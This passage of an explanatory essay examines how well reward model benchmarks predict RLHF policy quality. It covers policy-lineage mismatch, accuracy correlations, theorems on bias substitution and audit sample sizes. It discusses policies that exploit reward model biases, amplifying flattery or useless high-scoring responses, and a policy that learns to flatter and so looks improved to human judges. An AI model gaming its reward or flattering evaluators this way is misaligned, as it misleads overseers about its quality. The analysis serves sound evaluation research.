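| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
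| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy. But nine reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking responses, yet PPO training with it barely improved the policy.

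Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy, which started from a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the mismatch. Reward models that started from Tulu but had learned only from Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse. The gap remained when the researchers lowered β to 0.0325. Among the 14 reward models with a benchmark score of 49.8 or more, the correlation between that score and the PPO result is −0.72, because the five mismatched models scored high on the benchmark but produced weak policies.

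This matters for a generalist reward model, which is meant to serve many policies. DeepSeek-GRM started from Gemma-2-27B, so most policies it might train come from a different lineage. But all 17 reward models in the experiment were scalar, and a generative model might be less affected.

Using a different benchmark doesn't remove the problem. The Llama-based reward model also beat the matched one that scored 49.8 when both were tested on RM-Bench (70.1 to 66.3), on the original RewardBench (88.9 to 77.0) and on both parts of PPE, one of the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used for DeepSeek-GRM. PPE's developers had tried to avoid this kind of failure. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the performance of policies after RLHF. PPE has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses,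 and its developers checked it against the results of RLHF, which nobody had done for RewardBench. That makes it better evidence than RewardBench, but the results of Malik and colleagues show that a good PPE score doesn't predict good RLHF results for every policy.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest PPO policy. Malik and colleagues cite the same work as finding that reward models with different accuracy did about equally well in PPO. Both descriptions can be true if the policies performed similarly, but then the top-scoring model's last place means little.

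### Which errors accuracy misses

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and policy quality with a known true reward. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

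share of gain = (J(proxy policy) − J(start)) / (J(ideal policy) − J(start))

J is a policy's average true reward, and the ideal policy is optimised directly for that reward. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

With best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy on maths had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain on maths prompts. With PPO the correlation was only 0.15, lower than the correlation of 0.31 between accuracy on safety and the gain on maths. PPO trains one network on all subjects together, so an error in one subject may affect the others. Accuracy in every domain is therefore weak evidence that a policy will improve evenly across domains.

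Testing a reward model on responses from the policy's starting model didn't consistently help. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good response with an average one, which makes sense because PPO moves the policy towards responses with high rewards. These experiments used no KL penalty, and their reward models differed in the amount of random label noise, so they may understate how badly accuracy predicts the effect of a systematic bias.

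Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences, which affects training. At β = 0.1, scoring the better response 0.01 points higher raises its odds relative to the worse one by about 10%, while scoring it 1 point higher multiplies them by about 22,000. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ from those in training.

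*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some errors do little damage to a policy in training and a few help it. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions of accuracy that weight errors by their harm usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

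### Four starting policies with the same audit scores

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves two theorems about what a fixed set of test responses can show. Both concern a correction that makes a reward model rely less on one feature, such as length.

The first, Theorem 3.9, holds the reward model, the correction, the true reward, β and the audit distribution fixed. It shows that the correction can still lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting policy: success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Because the audit responses don't change, any score calculated from them, including ranking accuracy, win rate and style-controlled accuracy, is the same in all four cases, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response.

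A simple model shows how the proof works. Each response has a length φ₁, a level of confidence φ₂ and a quality φ₃. Only quality matters, but the reward model also rewards length and confidence:

true reward = w·φ₃

proxy reward = a·φ₁ + b·φ₂ + w·φ₃

The correction removes a·φ₁. In the starting policy's responses, all three features follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Length has a correlation of ρ₁₂ with confidence and ρ₁₃ with quality, and confidence is unrelated to quality. Multiplying the probability of each response by exp(proxy reward/β) leaves the spread and the correlations as they were and only shifts the averages. The term a·φ₁ shifts average length by a/β, and it carries the correlated features along, confidence by ρ₁₂·a/β and quality by ρ₁₃·a/β. Removing the term takes these shifts away:

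change in confidence = −ρ₁₂ · a/β

change in true reward = −ρ₁₃ · a·w/β

The correlations belong to the starting policy, so the audit responses don't reveal them. With a = β = 0.1 and w = 1, four starting policies could look like this:

| Starting policy | ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in length | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 | +0.3 | success |
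| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | success with a side effect |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | +0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 | overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount in every row, so a developer who measured only length after training would also conclude that the correction worked in all four. In rows 3 and 4, however, the policy's longer responses tend to be better, and the correction removes some of that quality.

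Theorem 3.10 shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome of correcting a reward model by comparing responses from two trained policies, one optimised against the original model and one against the corrected model. The comparison uses each policy's average true reward and its average on every untargeted biased feature. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined in terms of exactly these quantities. They are hard to obtain, since someone has to judge the true reward and list the features in advance.

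Theorem 3.9 is an existence result, so it doesn't establish how often real policies differ enough to change the outcome, although the results of Malik and colleagues suggest that a different starting policy can matter a great deal. The theorem also compares policies trained before and after a correction, so applying it to an uncorrected reward model requires a further argument.

The amplification formula supplies part of that argument. If flattery earns a bonus of 0.5 points and β = 0.1, a policy that starts with 0.1% flattering responses ends with 13%, while one that starts with 10% ends with 94%. No audit of the reward model alone can distinguish these two cases, but a paired test can reveal the bonus, which lets a developer calculate how bad the result could be for a given policy. An audit is therefore more informative here than in the theorem, provided that it tests the right feature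 and that the bonus is the same for the responses the policy later writes.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) addresses uncorrected reward models more directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises its result as showing that low expected error doesn't in general guarantee low regret, the true reward lost by optimising the proxy instead. Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one in 10,000, a useless response that it scores 2 points above the others. Its average error is 0.0002 points, and a test of 2,000 random responses has an 82% chance of missing the useless one. At β = 0.1, however, the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of that response by about 485 million and produces almost nothing else. A real training run would have to sample the response first, but a run that samples hundreds of thousands of responses probably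 would.

### How large a test has to be

Even a test of the right feature can miss a bias because it has too few items. Suppose a benchmark measures accuracy on 500 items with a plain style and on another 500 with an elaborate style, and accuracy is near 50% in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 · √(0.5·0.5/500 + 0.5·0.5/500) = 0.062

or about 6 points. If the measured difference is exactly zero, the true difference could still be 5 points in either direction. A test of this size has only about a 35% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Raising the chance to 80% takes nearly 1,600 items in each condition.

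A difference of 5 percentage points in win rate can matter. If the gaps in quality between paired responses follow the distribution that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, a reward bonus of 0.2 raises the favoured response's win rate from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.1, the same bonus raises the share of responses with the feature from 10% to 45%.

Using the same 500 items in both conditions reduces the margin of error, because only the items whose verdict changes add noise. If 10% of the verdicts change, the margin shrinks to about 2.8 percentage points. Measuring the change in score instead of accuracy also helps. If the change varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 point, 500 pairs give a margin of 0.09 points, enough to detect a bonus of 0.2. Just bringing the margin down to the limit of 0.046 points for β = 0.1 would take about 1,800 pairs, and the limit of 0.009 points for β =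 0.02 would take about 45,000. DeepSeek-GRM's scores also vary from run to run, so it would need more pairs or several runs per pair.

Benchmarks often have few items for each skill or bias they test. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts on precise instructions, so the top model's score of 66.3% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points. JudgeBiasBench kept an average of 375 pairs for each bias. Samples of this size can reveal large biases, but showing that a bias is absent requires a stricter test. The developer has to set the largest acceptable bias before testing, then show that the measured bias plus its margin of error is below that limit.

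### Features that nobody tested

A reward model could pass a large, careful test for every bias in JudgeBiasBench and still favour a feature that the benchmark doesn't cover. Responses have an unlimited number of features, and testing for a bias towards one gives little evidence about another unless the two usually occur together. For example, nobody had put goblins on a list of biases before OpenAI's models began to mention them. *Reward Bias Substitution* acknowledges this limit in its own method, which can at best certify that no bias moved to another feature "within the measured panel".

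An automated search can extend the list, but it depends on a language model to suggest and judge features. A short training run can also expose biases that no one has identified, because optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overvalues, and people can then compare responses from before and after training. The run can still miss features that this policy never produces or that become common only after longer training.

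*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that training runs are also expensive and noisy, and that their results depend on choices such as the algorithm and the amount of computing. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a reward model of similar size on RewardBench 2 took about eight minutes. The 2023 paper also notes that if human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the policy, the same mistakes can affect both. A policy that has learned to flatter may then look like an improvement. Checks against known facts, such as the trivia questions that exposed the harm from a length penalty, avoid this problem for factual accuracy.

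### A full set of evidence

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies from different lineages, using best-of-n or a short training run. Researchers should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as true reward. They should also report how much the correction changes the overall size of the rewards, which affects training but not accuracy.

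The same tests would work for an uncorrected reward model, with each starting policy as the baseline. Tests of a generalist model would need prompts from every domain it is meant to cover, since a bias can be strong in maths and weak in general knowledge. Comparing the model with a second reward model, trained on the same prompts with the same settings, would help separate the reward model's effects from those of the training method.

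Liu and colleagues support their claim about DeepSeek-GRM with accuracy on benchmarks including RewardBench, PPE and RMB, in which a language model ranked the responses. Some of this evidence goes beyond accuracy by subject, since RewardBench contains adversarial pairs (in which the worse response is meant to look better), and PPE and RMB include lists of more than two responses, which resemble best-of-n. The last column of the table covers only the evidence they present. They planned to release the models, which would allow other researchers to gather the remaining evidence.

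| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves open | Presented for DeepSeek-GRM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by domain | Uneven accuracy across subjects | Small biases towards surface features, effects of training | Yes |
| Paired tests of single features | The bonus for each feature, in points | Features not on the list | Only indirectly, through adversarial pairs |
| Automated bias search | Features that nobody suspected | Biases that the search's judge shares | No |
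| Best-of-n with two policies of different lineage | Effects of mild optimisation | Effects of stronger optimisation | In part, through fixed lists of responses |
| Short training runs with the same two policies | Effects of stronger optimisation, including unexpected habits | Longer runs, other policies and other values of β | No, left to future work |
| Tracking of untargeted features and true reward in those policies | Side effects, and biases that move to another feature | Features that nobody measured | No |
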